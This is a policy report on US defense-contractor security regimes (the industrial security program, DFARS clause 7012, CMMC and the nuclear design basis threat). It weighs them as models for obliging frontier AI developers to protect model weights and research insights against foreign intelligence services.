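# US defense contractor security rules as a precedent for AI developers' duty to resist foreign intelligence services

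## Defense contractors, their secrets and the comparison with AI developers

The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025, relies on private companies for goods and services that range from weapon systems to maintenance. To do this work, the companies keep sensitive government information in their own buildings and on their own computers. Foreign intelligence services try to steal it by hacking, recruiting insiders or other covert means. When a foreign intelligence service targets a private company, how much of the protection is the company's job?

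The United States places much of the responsibility for protecting defense secrets on the contractors that hold them. Since 1993 it has run a program for companies that hold classified information, and since the 2010s it has added cybersecurity duties for companies that hold less sensitive material. Researchers now cite these rules as a possible model for developers of the most capable AI systems, whose technology foreign states also have reason to steal.

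The defense rules reach many firms. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) that DoD has about 200,000 private suppliers, known as the defense industrial base. About 150,000 of them, or roughly three-quarters, are small businesses. GAO describes a growing danger to these companies from advanced persistent threats, the rules' term for skilled, well-resourced attackers, usually states, that pursue a target over a long time. In 2025 two US intelligence bodies reported that state attackers were targeting these companies for sensitive information.

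The government gives contractors some direct help. The National Security Agency (NSA) shares threat intelligence with them for free and looks for weak points in their networks. Its services had only about 1,600 participants in August 2025, less than 1 percent of the industrial base. Project Spectrum, a free DoD program of cybersecurity training and advice, had 21,535 participating companies, or about one in nine. Going by these figures, most contractors must defend themselves against foreign intelligence services with only the staff and tools they can pay for.

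### What contractors hold

US rules sort the government information that contractors hold by how much protection it needs. A company that builds a radar for a fighter aircraft could easily hold all three main kinds.

**Classified information** is government information whose release would damage national security. Officials mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how serious the damage would be. At the radar company, the radar's wartime-only frequencies are a likely example.

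**Controlled unclassified information (CUI)** is information that is not classified but that a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. The engineering drawings for the radar's antenna would normally be CUI. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, a part of DoD's purchasing rules, lists engineering drawings, specifications and source code among its examples of technical information. A foreign service that collected enough of this material could copy components or search them for weaknesses without seeing a classified page. An executive order of November 2010 created the category. Its single marking replaced older labels such as "for official use only", according to *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications* (Sekiteri, 2025).

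The definition of CUI excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an executive branch agency nor was created or held for one. Inventions that a firm makes with its own money for its own customers are therefore not CUI. On the same reading, an AI model that a company trains for the commercial market is not CUI either, even if a foreign state wants it.

**Federal contract information** is the least sensitive kind. It is information, not intended for public release, that the government provides or the company produces under a contract, such as the radar's delivery schedule. It excludes material the government has already published and simple transactional details, such as those needed to process a payment. The definition is in a clause of the general federal purchasing rules formerly numbered FAR 52.204-21 and now numbered FAR 52.240-93, according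 to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*.

### Three sets of rules

The National Industrial Security Program, created by Executive Order 12829 in January 1993, protects classified information held by companies. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Department of Defense, oversees most of the companies in the program and admits each one only after vetting it and its leaders. Contractors must then report a large amount of information about their security procedures to DCSA, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025).

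DFARS clause 7012, which DoD writes into its contracts, protects unclassified defense information, chiefly the controlled unclassified information (CUI) that a contract involves. DFARS is DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. A contractor under the clause must meet the 110 requirements of a federal cybersecurity standard, NIST SP 800-171, report cyber incidents to DoD's Cyber Crime Center, and pass the same duties down to its subcontractors. GAO dates the 110 requirements to 2016, while Sekiteri says the clause took effect on December 31, 2017. The clause's text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), also requires contractors to provide "adequate security", which it defines as protection in proportion to the consequences and probability of a loss. The definition doesn't mention attackers, so a foreign intelligence service affects the level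 of protection required only by making a loss more likely or more harmful.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is DoD's program for checking that contractors follow the cybersecurity rules. In 2019 DoD's inspector general found that companies were not consistently protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) as their contracts required. DoD set up CMMC in 2020, simplified it after complaints about cost and complexity, and began writing it into contracts on November 10, 2025. An office under DoD's chief information officer runs the program, and a private body, The Cyber AB, accredits the outside assessors. CMMC's three levels cover federal contract information, CUI and the most critical CUI. The top level adds 24 requirements for defending against advanced persistent threats. DoD suspended the program's second phase in July 2026. At the end of August, SecurityInfoWatch's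 *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026) described that phase as still on hold, with self-assessments continuing.

Companies accept all three sets of rules in order to win contracts or gain access to information. Mitch and colleagues contrast this with mandatory regulation, such as the licensing of nuclear power plants, where an operator cannot lawfully do business outside the rules. A manufacturer that wants no defense work can ignore the industrial security program, clause 7012 and CMMC. Firms that depend on military orders still have a strong incentive to accept the rules. Under CMMC, a bidder must have the required status by the time DoD awards the contract. Because contractors pass duties down the supply chain, the rules also bind small suppliers that never sign anything with DoD.

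Mitch and colleagues also point out that these rules serve a different purpose from most industrial regulation. The defense rules extend the government's own protections to places that now hold its information, whereas rules for chemical plants or the electric grid exist because companies would otherwise spend too little on security. DoD can set the terms because the secrets belong to the government.

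### Frontier AI developers and model weights

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available at the time. Mitch and colleagues add the condition that the models pose elevated risks if someone steals, misuses or compromises them. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have published frameworks for securing such models.

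Among AI developers' assets, model weights have drawn the most attention. These are the numbers a model acquires in training, when a developer runs enormous amounts of data through very large numbers of specialized chips. The weights hold nearly everything the training achieved, so anyone who copies them has the model.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* explains why a thief would choose the weights over anything else a developer owns. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, but estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A thief with the weights needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. A state that steals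 them therefore does not need the data, chips and research that produced the model.

The thief also escapes the developer's control, because a company can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts when it serves its model over the internet, but not when someone runs a stolen copy. Mitch and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its latest Claude model might help someone develop biological weapons. Google tightened its security when a Gemini model neared a threshold for assisting damaging cyberattacks. For an intelligence service, a copy without restrictions could be worth more than the money it saves. The developer also cannot take a copy back. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

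Model weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because copying them out of a network takes time and leaves traces. The research ideas behind a model are much smaller and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), points out that such an idea can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. These ideas are valuable in their own right. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

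### RAND's five security levels

RAND built a scale from SL1 to SL5 to rate how well a developer protects its weights. Each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, which RAND describes by the people, time and money available for a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale.

| Level | Attacker that the protection should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
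| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has far less but already has access |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
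| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

SL4 is the first security level that addresses foreign intelligence services. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out operations on the scale of SL4 more than 100 times a year, so a developer that stops at SL3 is open to routine attacks by these states. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4.

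RAND says that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, but only that a system at SL5, the highest level, "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and deploy.

Hacking is only part of the problem at these levels. RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribery, extortion, having an agent apply for a job and compromising the equipment a developer buys. Defense security officers have dealt with the same methods for decades.

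### Why people turn to the defense rules

The defense rules are an appealing precedent partly because they require private firms to plan for attacks by foreign states, which few commercial security regimes do. Mitch and colleagues included both the industrial security program and clause 7012 in their study of regimes that might inform AI security. They argue that market incentives may not be enough to make AI developers defend themselves against highly capable states, because companies racing one another may see security as something that slows them down. They also found that developers' published frameworks drew on different standards and set different thresholds for action. They make only a modest case for the defense rules, declining to call any existing regime a best practice, and they could not tell which regimes produce the best security because too little data on the results is public.

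AI developers can also use standards from the defense rules. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists NIST SP 800-172, a set of enhanced requirements designed to counter advanced persistent threats, among the standards that developers could follow to protect their weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) aims for the top level of RAND's scale, and its references include the intelligence community's specifications for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets and an NSA test for signals that leak from electronic equipment.

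The higher a developer's security level on RAND's scale, the more it resembles a defense contractor with classified work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures for protecting the research ideas behind models, which at SL4 and SL5 include shielded and compartmented facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on employees' travel. Several of the experts they consulted who had backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the more advanced physical protections were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

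Companies may also be unable to carry out some of these measures alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that parts of the top two levels might require government help, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise suggests that developers may come to need support from their state's intelligence and security agencies. The US government already works with private firms in this way through the industrial security program, in which officials vet a company and oversee its security while the company runs its own business. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and calls for a national effort to reach SL5.

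## Four kinds of duty to resist an attacker

A rule that makes a company responsible for protecting a secret can require it to keep the secret safe whatever happens, install certain protections, be able to hold off a certain kind of attacker, or tell the government when something goes wrong. Governments often combine these duties, but each differs in who bears the loss when a foreign intelligence service gets through.

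### What each duty demands

An **outcome duty** requires a company not to lose the asset, whoever attacks. A company that loses it has breached the duty even if it took every sensible precaution. The company therefore has a reason to look for whatever reduces the risk most, including measures that no regulator has thought of, and to turn down secrets it can't protect. It also has a reason to hide a theft that nobody else has noticed. Mitch and colleagues use the similar term "outcome-based" for a milder standard, which sets a security goal and lets the company choose how to reach it, so a company could meet the standard and still lose the asset.

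A **safeguards duty** requires a company to put listed protections in place. A missing protection is a breach even if nobody ever attacks. If a thief gets past all the listed protections, the company has still done its duty, and the people harmed by the theft bear the loss. For a defense secret, those people are the government and the public. The company knows in advance what to spend and inspectors know what to look for, but the company has little reason to go beyond the list. Lists also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the federal security program for chemical plants, which found that officials had not updated the program's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade.

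An **attacker-standard duty** requires a company to be able to withstand a stated kind of attacker, such as a criminal gang with a given budget. The company is in breach if its defenses could not withstand that attacker, and a realistic test can show this before any real attack. After a theft, the company is responsible for the loss if it should have been able to stop the thief, while the government or the public bears the loss from a stronger one. The duty encourages companies to test their defenses and fix what fails, but it also encourages them to blame a foreign state after a theft. CMMC's top level resembles this duty because its extra requirements are aimed at advanced persistent threats, but a contractor meets those requirements by putting listed measures in place.

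A **reporting duty** requires a company to tell the government about attacks, suspicious contacts and losses, and to cooperate afterwards. A company breaches it by staying silent or reporting late. The duty doesn't shift the losses from a theft to anyone else, but one company's report can help the government warn others or send help. In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of US nuclear plants that they had a 15-minute deadline for notifying it of security events, according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2007). A reporting duty works poorly alongside an outcome duty, because a company that reports a theft also admits breaching that duty. It can also favor companies that don't look for intruders, unless a safeguards duty makes them monitor their systems.

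### Three hard cases

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the antenna drawings from the company designing a fighter aircraft's radar. The table shows how each duty applies to three versions of the theft.

| How the service got the drawings | Outcome duty | Safeguards duty | Attacker-standard duty | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It used a software flaw that nobody else knew about | Broken | Kept, if the listed protections were in place | Possibly broken, if the standard covers attackers with such flaws | Kept, if the company reports the theft on discovering it |
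| It recruited an employee who had passed vetting | Broken | Kept, if the company screened staff and limited access as required | Possibly broken, if the standard covers help from insiders | Broken, if the company kept quiet about warning signs |
| It robbed a small subcontractor | Broken, if the duty follows the drawings | Kept by the radar company if it passed the duty on; perhaps broken by the subcontractor | Probably broken by the subcontractor, if the same standard applies to it | Broken, if the subcontractor tells nobody |

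In the software case, no patch exists because the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw. A list of safeguards can require the radar company to install patches quickly, but that wouldn't fix this flaw. Under an attacker-standard duty, the company must withstand state hackers, so it should expect them to know of such flaws and have other barriers behind the software. Even so, one successful theft doesn't prove that the company breached its duty. A few state operations could still succeed against a company at RAND's SL4, so an investigator would have to judge the defenses themselves.

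The recruited employee passed the screening and needs the drawings for work, so the theft may not require a break-in. If government officials did the vetting, an outcome duty holds the company responsible for their mistake. A reporting duty is more useful here than in the other two cases. If managers noticed unexplained foreign contacts or requests for unrelated files and told nobody, the company had breached that duty before it lost anything, and a report might have prevented the theft.

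The subcontractor might be a machine shop with 20 employees. If the radar company is responsible for the drawings wherever they go, it has to worry about a network it doesn't run, so it may keep the work in-house or choose larger suppliers. If the radar company only has to pass on a list of safeguards, the shop may sign a contract that it doesn't have the staff to carry out. The shop could not meet an attacker-standard duty that required it to stop a state.

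The outcome duty can make the radar company liable in all three cases, even if it did nothing wrong. A government might still want to impose this duty, or one of the milder ones, because without one companies may spend too little on security.

### Why companies spend too little

A company that minimizes its costs spends on security until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected losses. This works well when the company suffers all the harm from a theft, but leads to too little security when most of the harm falls on outsiders.

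A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Let *z* be the company's security spending in millions of dollars, and let the chance of a theft be 0.5/(1 + *z*), which is 50 percent if the company spends nothing. A theft costs the company $50 million. Its spending and expected loss add up to *z* + 25/(1 + *z*), which is lowest when it spends $4 million, leaving a 10 percent chance of theft. If the theft also costs outsiders $750 million, the expected cost to everyone is *z* + 400/(1 + *z*), which is lowest when the company spends $19 million, leaving a 2.5 percent chance. A company that considers only its own losses would therefore stop at $4 million and leave outsiders exposed to the higher risk.

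Mitch and colleagues found this reasoning behind several US security regimes. They argue that a firm may lack the incentive to prevent a disaster that would hurt the public more than the firm, such as a release from a nuclear reactor or sabotage at a chemical plant. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. In other industries, the danger is that one careless company can bring down a shared system. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States, the electricity industry set up voluntary reliability standards. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and after an even larger blackout in 2003, Congress made such standards enforceable.

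The size of the gap for an AI developer depends partly on who steals the model. A rival that sold access to a stolen model could take the developer's customers, so the developer has its own reason to prevent the theft. A foreign intelligence service that quietly used the model for hacking might do the developer very little harm, while the victims of the hacking would be harmed. Competition between developers can widen the gap. Former employees of leading AI companies have described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by fear of losing speed. If every developer has to meet the same requirement, none of them loses ground to the others by meeting it.

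Each duty closes the gap differently. An outcome duty with full compensation would add the outsiders' $750 million in losses to the company's own, so spending $19 million on protection would minimize its total cost. But a company can't pay out more than it has. In the same model, a firm with $100 million to lose would spend only about $6 million, because any harm beyond $100 million would cost it nothing. A safeguards duty avoids this problem by requiring specific protections, but the regulator must then know which ones are worth the money.

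Some people doubt that AI developers need such a push. Mitch and colleagues summarize their argument that developers already want to protect their intellectual property and reputations, that several have published security frameworks, and that many have the money and expertise to act alone. Strict requirements might also shut out smaller firms or help competitors in China that face lighter rules. These arguments are weaker for theft by an intelligence service, which mainly hurts other people, than for theft that would hurt the developer.

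### A company against a state

The underinvestment argument depends on security spending being effective, but spending may achieve very little against the strongest states. If the extra $15 million in the example lowered the chance of theft by only one percentage point, it would prevent $8 million in expected harm, and the company would do better to keep the money. An outcome duty against an attacker at the top of RAND's scale would make the company liable for thefts by foreign governments without making the asset much safer.

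However, states don't put their full strength into every theft. Most operations against a company will be routine, and better security can help stop them. A company also controls things that no agency can manage from outside, such as whom it hires, which computers it connects to the internet and how many copies of a secret exist. A company's inability to match a state is therefore a good reason to limit its duty rather than remove it. US nuclear regulation has had a limit of this kind since 1967.

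### The exemption for enemy attacks on nuclear plants

Under the federal energy regulation 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a license to build and operate a reactor need not provide "design features or other measures for the specific purpose of protection" against attacks by an enemy of the United States. This exemption covers sabotage and applies whether the enemy is a foreign government or another person (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, 1967).

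The rule came out of a dispute over two reactors that a Florida utility applied in 1966 to build at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, wanted the licensing board to consider a possible Cuban attack on them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused, and in September 1967 it made this policy a rule. It argued that nobody could predict how an enemy would attack or design a civilian plant to survive every modern weapon. It also argued that defense against enemies was the military's job, that the whole nation shared the risk, and that some of the information needed to assess such attacks was secret. All of these arguments could apply to a company facing a foreign intelligence service.

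Siegel sued and lost. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) that Congress had not meant applicants to prove their plants invulnerable to foreign enemies. They did have to show that a plant was secure against their "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity". The court also listed keeping privately held nuclear material safe from loss or diversion among Congress's concerns.

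Nuclear power plants must still be able to repel the violent attacker that regulators describe in the "design basis threat." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2008), the first version, in the late 1970s, reflected the principle that plants need not defend against enemies of the United States. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, nevertheless includes attackers who have military training and are willing to die. They may use automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs, help from insiders and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret.

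The 1967 exemption depends on who the attacker is, while the design basis threat depends on what the attacker can do. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses reactors, said the exemption was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out. It said the design basis threat did not focus on attackers' identity, sponsors or nationality. On this reading, a plant must be ready for a recruited employee or a hacker who falls within the design basis threat, even if a foreign government is behind them.

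The NRC set the threat that nuclear plants must be able to resist at the largest adversary "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". Plants therefore don't need missiles to shoot down a hijacked airliner, because only the military may use such weapons. They must still plan how to limit the damage if an airliner hits. The NRC refused to draw a fixed line between the company's responsibilities and the government's, saying that one was neither possible nor desirable.

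Critics object to limiting the threat a defender must prepare for to what that defender can handle. The advocacy group Public Citizen made this argument in a court brief against the 2007 rule. Members of the public told the NRC that if private guards could not stop some attacks, the federal government should take over the plants' security. The NRC replied that it had no authority to do that or to demand troops, and that a second force inside a plant would confuse the chain of command. The critics had a point, because a rule that leaves some attackers to the government doesn't guarantee that anyone will be there to stop them.

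The duty also depends on testing. Since 1991 the NRC has staged mock attacks on power plants, but its commissioners voted in April 2026 to stop leading them by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plant operators will then run the mock attacks while the NRC observes.

In June the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further and proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the design basis threat but require plants to provide "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance", terms the agency considers equivalent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemned the plan as a way to save reactor owners money.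 As of July, the NRC expected to publish the final rule on January 11, 2027.

The exemption for enemy attacks has remained through all these changes, and the NRC repeated it in its 2026 licensing rules for advanced reactors. Its wording covers "attacks and destructive acts" but doesn't mention theft. A separate design basis threat applies to the theft of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon. Fuel facilities that hold enough of it must be able to stop thieves with military training and inside help, and the rule makes no exception for thieves who work for a foreign state.

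## Cleared companies and the industrial security program

The National Industrial Security Program controls who may own a company that holds classified information, who may work with that information and where the company may keep it. The company must also report anything that looks like espionage. Government officials make most of the judgments about whom to trust, while the company runs its own security from day to day. Unlike the rules for nuclear fuel facilities, which describe the training and weapons of the thieves a facility must be ready for, the program does not define the attackers a company must be ready for.

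### From the 1993 order to the current rule

Federal agencies ran separate security programs for their contractors until President George H. W. Bush's 1993 order replaced them with a single one. That program also covers the government's licensees and grantees, according to the National Archives' text of *Executive Order 12829* (1993). The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* lists both protection and cost savings as the order's aims.

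The National Security Council sets the program's overall policy. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, monitors the program and writes a directive that binds the agencies. The Secretary of Defense issues the operating manual that companies must follow. In December 2020 DoD turned that manual into a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). Companies had until August 2021 to comply, and another year to start reporting employees' foreign travel to DoD.

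Five agencies oversee companies under the program: DoD, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. DoD's DCSA covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, on behalf of DoD and 35 other agencies, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

The rule covers classified information that a company develops for the government as well as information the government provides. Companies must protect it "in a manner equivalent to its protection within the executive branch". The standard is therefore the government's own security, and a company's duties change in response to a stronger attacker only if officials tighten the requirements.

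### How a company becomes cleared

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information up to a stated level. A company can't apply for one itself. It must have a sponsor, either a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance, and the sponsor must have a real need for the company to see classified information. That need can arise before any contract exists, for example when a company has to read classified specifications to prepare a bid. The Air Force or the aircraft's main contractor might sponsor the maker of the fighter's radar.

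DCSA then examines the company, which must operate under US law, have its premises in the United States or a US territory, and have a record of honest business dealings. The company also needs enough cleared employees to run its security program.

A cleared company must have three security officials. The senior management official has ultimate authority over the site and can't delegate accountability for it. The facility security officer directs the security measures. The insider threat official runs a program to detect employees who might misuse their access. All three must hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's and must normally be US citizens. One person may hold more than one post, so the owner of a small firm might hold all three. A company that processes classified information on its own computers must also appoint a manager for the security of those systems.

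DCSA can also require clearances for majority owners, directors and other executives who could influence classified work, or it can let the company's board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board affirms that the person will have no access to classified information and can't adversely affect the company's classified work.

An industrial security representative at a local DCSA office handles the case, while specialists at headquarters study the company's ownership. No employee may see classified information until DCSA grants the clearance, even if this delays the contract. DCSA can grant an interim clearance. A final clearance stays in force until the government ends it.

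The clearance gives the company access to secrets, but the company needs separate approval to keep them on its premises. GAO reports that about 8,000 cleared facilities hold no classified material or classified computer systems, because their employees do that work at government sites or at other companies. A main contractor must hold a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors will see the secrets.

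### Foreign owners and the remedies

Owning a company is a legal way to get close to its secrets, so the program treats foreign ownership as a security question. Every applicant must disclose foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and sources of income. DCSA then asks whether a foreign interest could direct the company's affairs in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. It weighs factors such as any record of espionage against US targets, the sensitivity of the information and any stake held by a foreign government.

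If DCSA finds such "foreign ownership, control, or influence", the company can't get a clearance until it puts a remedy in place. When the problem is a foreign loan or customer, the company might renegotiate the debt, find other customers or separate the division that does classified work. For foreign ownership, DCSA can choose from a series of arrangements that take more power from the owner as its stake grows.

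| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Holds shares but has no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can have no unauthorized access to classified information, and renews the certification every year |
| Has a right to a board seat but doesn't control the company | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen with no ties to the owner joins the board |
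| Effectively owns or controls the company, and keeps a voice in the business | Special security agreement | The owner may have directors on the board but not a majority, and the company adopts a detailed set of security measures |
| Owns the company but gives up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens, whom the government approves, vote the owner's shares and sit on the board |

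The choice between the last two rows affects which classified information the company can see. Under a special security agreement, officials must generally decide that access is in the national interest before the company can see the most sensitive information, including Top Secret material, codes and nuclear weapons data. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust faces no such limit, because the owner does little more than collect profits. The owner may keep a veto over a few matters, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of the business. The legal difference between the two arrangements is that the owner transfers title to the shares in a voting trust but only the votes in a proxy agreement.

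If a European company bought the radar maker, any of these arrangements except a board resolution would require the radar maker to set up a committee of cleared directors to supervise security. DCSA would meet the committee at least once a year. The radar maker would also write one plan to keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they weren't entitled to see, and another to separate its email and networks from the parent's. The two companies generally couldn't share an address.

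The company must also report takeover talks with a foreign buyer when they begin and submit a plan for dealing with the buyer's influence. If it already has a clearance, it can keep it as long as it negotiates a remedy in good faith and classified information doesn't appear to be at risk. DCSA can change the terms later if the company's ownership, its debts or the threat from a foreign intelligence service changes.

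According to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), about 630 of more than 12,000 cleared facilities had agreements of this kind in June 2017. These agreements have become more elaborate. The average time to approve and implement one rose from 93 days in the government's 2015 report to Congress to 204 days in its 2017 report, partly because officials were reviewing more information.

### Duties after the clearance

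A cleared company shares the work of protecting secrets with the government, most clearly in the vetting of staff. The company decides which employees need access and must keep the number to a minimum. It may not build up a reserve of cleared people for future work. The government investigates each person and decides whether to grant a clearance, and some agencies also require a polygraph test. Before seeing any secrets, the employee must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government. If officials suspend or revoke the clearance, the company must cut off access at once. Foreign citizens can get only limited access, and only when they have rare skills needed for an urgent contract.

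Checks on employees continue after they are cleared. Automated record searches can flag a problem between full reinvestigations, and DCSA must then decide what the alert means. Contractors have complained about how it does this. In September 2026 they were pressing the agency for figures on how it handles and resolves alerts, as Jamison (2026) reports in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*.

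Companies build the protections for their computers and storage, and the government approves them. A DCSA specialist must authorize a system before it processes classified information, and the agency oversees about 5,500 such systems. Companies keep documents in government-approved safes or vaults. Equipment too large for a safe goes into a closed area that meets set requirements. Officials may also require layers of protection, such as fences, alarms, patrols and cameras.

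The insider threat program is mainly the company's responsibility. Each company must collect security, computer and personnel records and other information that could point to a dangerous insider, and report what it finds. All cleared employees take yearly training on how adversaries recruit insiders and which behavior should cause concern. The company must also track employees who break security rules, to tell careless people from possible spies, and discipline them on a graduated scale.

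DCSA staff in six of the 12 discussion groups that GAO held in 2025 said that many companies weren't running these programs effectively. One inspector described a five-person firm whose staff said their program consisted of looking at each other. The example is extreme, but it illustrates a problem with applying the same requirement to an aircraft manufacturer and a tiny consultancy, since a firm of five may have nobody who can watch the others impartially.

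### What a company must report

The reporting rules reach well beyond confirmed thefts. Several kinds of report matter most for resisting a foreign intelligence service:

- **Suspected espionage.** A company must promptly send the FBI a written report of actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of its sites, with a copy to DCSA.
- **Suspicious contacts.** It must tell DCSA when anyone, of any nationality, tries to get unauthorized access to classified information. It must also report a contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting a cleared employee.
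- **Adverse information.** It must report facts that cast doubt on a cleared employee's integrity or ability to protect secrets, even if the employee has left. Rumor and innuendo don't count. Court rulings dating back to 1967 shield companies from defamation claims over reports that the government requires.
- **Losses.** After a possible loss or compromise, the company must investigate immediately. If it confirms one, it must report promptly and then send a final report that names the person responsible and explains what it has done to prevent another.

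Contractors with classified DoD work must also immediately report any cyber incident on a classified system. The report must describe the method of attack, include a sample of the malicious software if the company found one, and summarize the defense information the attackers may have reached. DoD can then ask for access to the company's equipment to determine what information left the network.

A main contractor must also tell DCSA if it learns that a subcontractor can't protect classified information, and a subcontractor must do the same about the company above it. If the machine shop has classified work, for example, the radar maker must report the shop on learning that it can't protect that information.

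The government is supposed to use these reports to warn other companies. DCSA looks for patterns among suspicious contacts, passes cases to investigators and sends threat information back to industry. Its counterintelligence agents sometimes join inspections. A senior manager must take classified threat reports into account when making decisions. But GAO found in 2018 that many sites couldn't receive or store classified messages, so officials sometimes asked the FBI to deliver warnings in person. The agency's analysts were also falling behind. Reports of suspicious contacts rose by almost 18 percent in a year, while the directorate that studied them grew by 7 percent.

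Companies can get more information about hacking from a voluntary program run by DoD's Cyber Crime Center. The center began seeking new members in May 2026 after a short pause in admissions (Host, 2026, *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program*).

### Inspections and ratings

Companies must inspect themselves at least once a year. The senior manager certifies to DCSA that the inspection took place, that the company corrected the problems it found, and that management supports the security program. DCSA staff in half of GAO's discussion groups said that poor self-inspections were usually a sign of problems, and that some companies just filled in the form.

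DCSA checks cleared companies mainly through security reviews. The agency usually gives notice but can arrive unannounced, and its staff may examine any area or container a company controls. A small firm with no classified material on site might need one inspector for a day, while a large plant needs a team. Reviewers follow classified work through its stages, check compliance, look at what the company does to counter likely threats, and suggest improvements.

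Each review ends with one of five ratings: superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Under the scoring system in DCSA's *Intro to the Security Rating Score*, a company that broadly complies starts with 100 points and can earn up to 160. It needs 131 points for a commendable rating and 151 for a superior one. A company with a critical weakness, or a serious one that runs through its whole program, can't count as broadly compliant. The system allows no isolated serious weaknesses at a site without classified material, one at a site that stores it and two at a site that also has classified computers. Larger operations are therefore allowed more serious weaknesses, although they also have more for a spy to steal.

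An unsatisfactory rating leads to another inspection within 30 days, and a marginal one within 120 days. These ratings describe how well a company follows its security program. They aren't based on attempts to break in, so even a superior rating doesn't prove that the company could keep out a determined state.

### How many companies DCSA reaches

DoD policy generally calls for a review every 12 months at sites that hold classified material or operate under a foreign ownership agreement, and every 18 months at other sites. DCSA has fallen far short of this schedule in recent years. In fiscal year 2023, 9,611 of its 12,519 facilities were due for a review, and it completed 3,618 (38 percent).

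The pandemic explains part of the backlog. DCSA completed only 49 reviews in fiscal year 2021 and 2,775 in 2022, though it also monitored companies remotely. The number rose to 4,692 in 2024 and fell to 4,634 in 2025. At that rate, the agency reviews a little over a third of its facilities each year.

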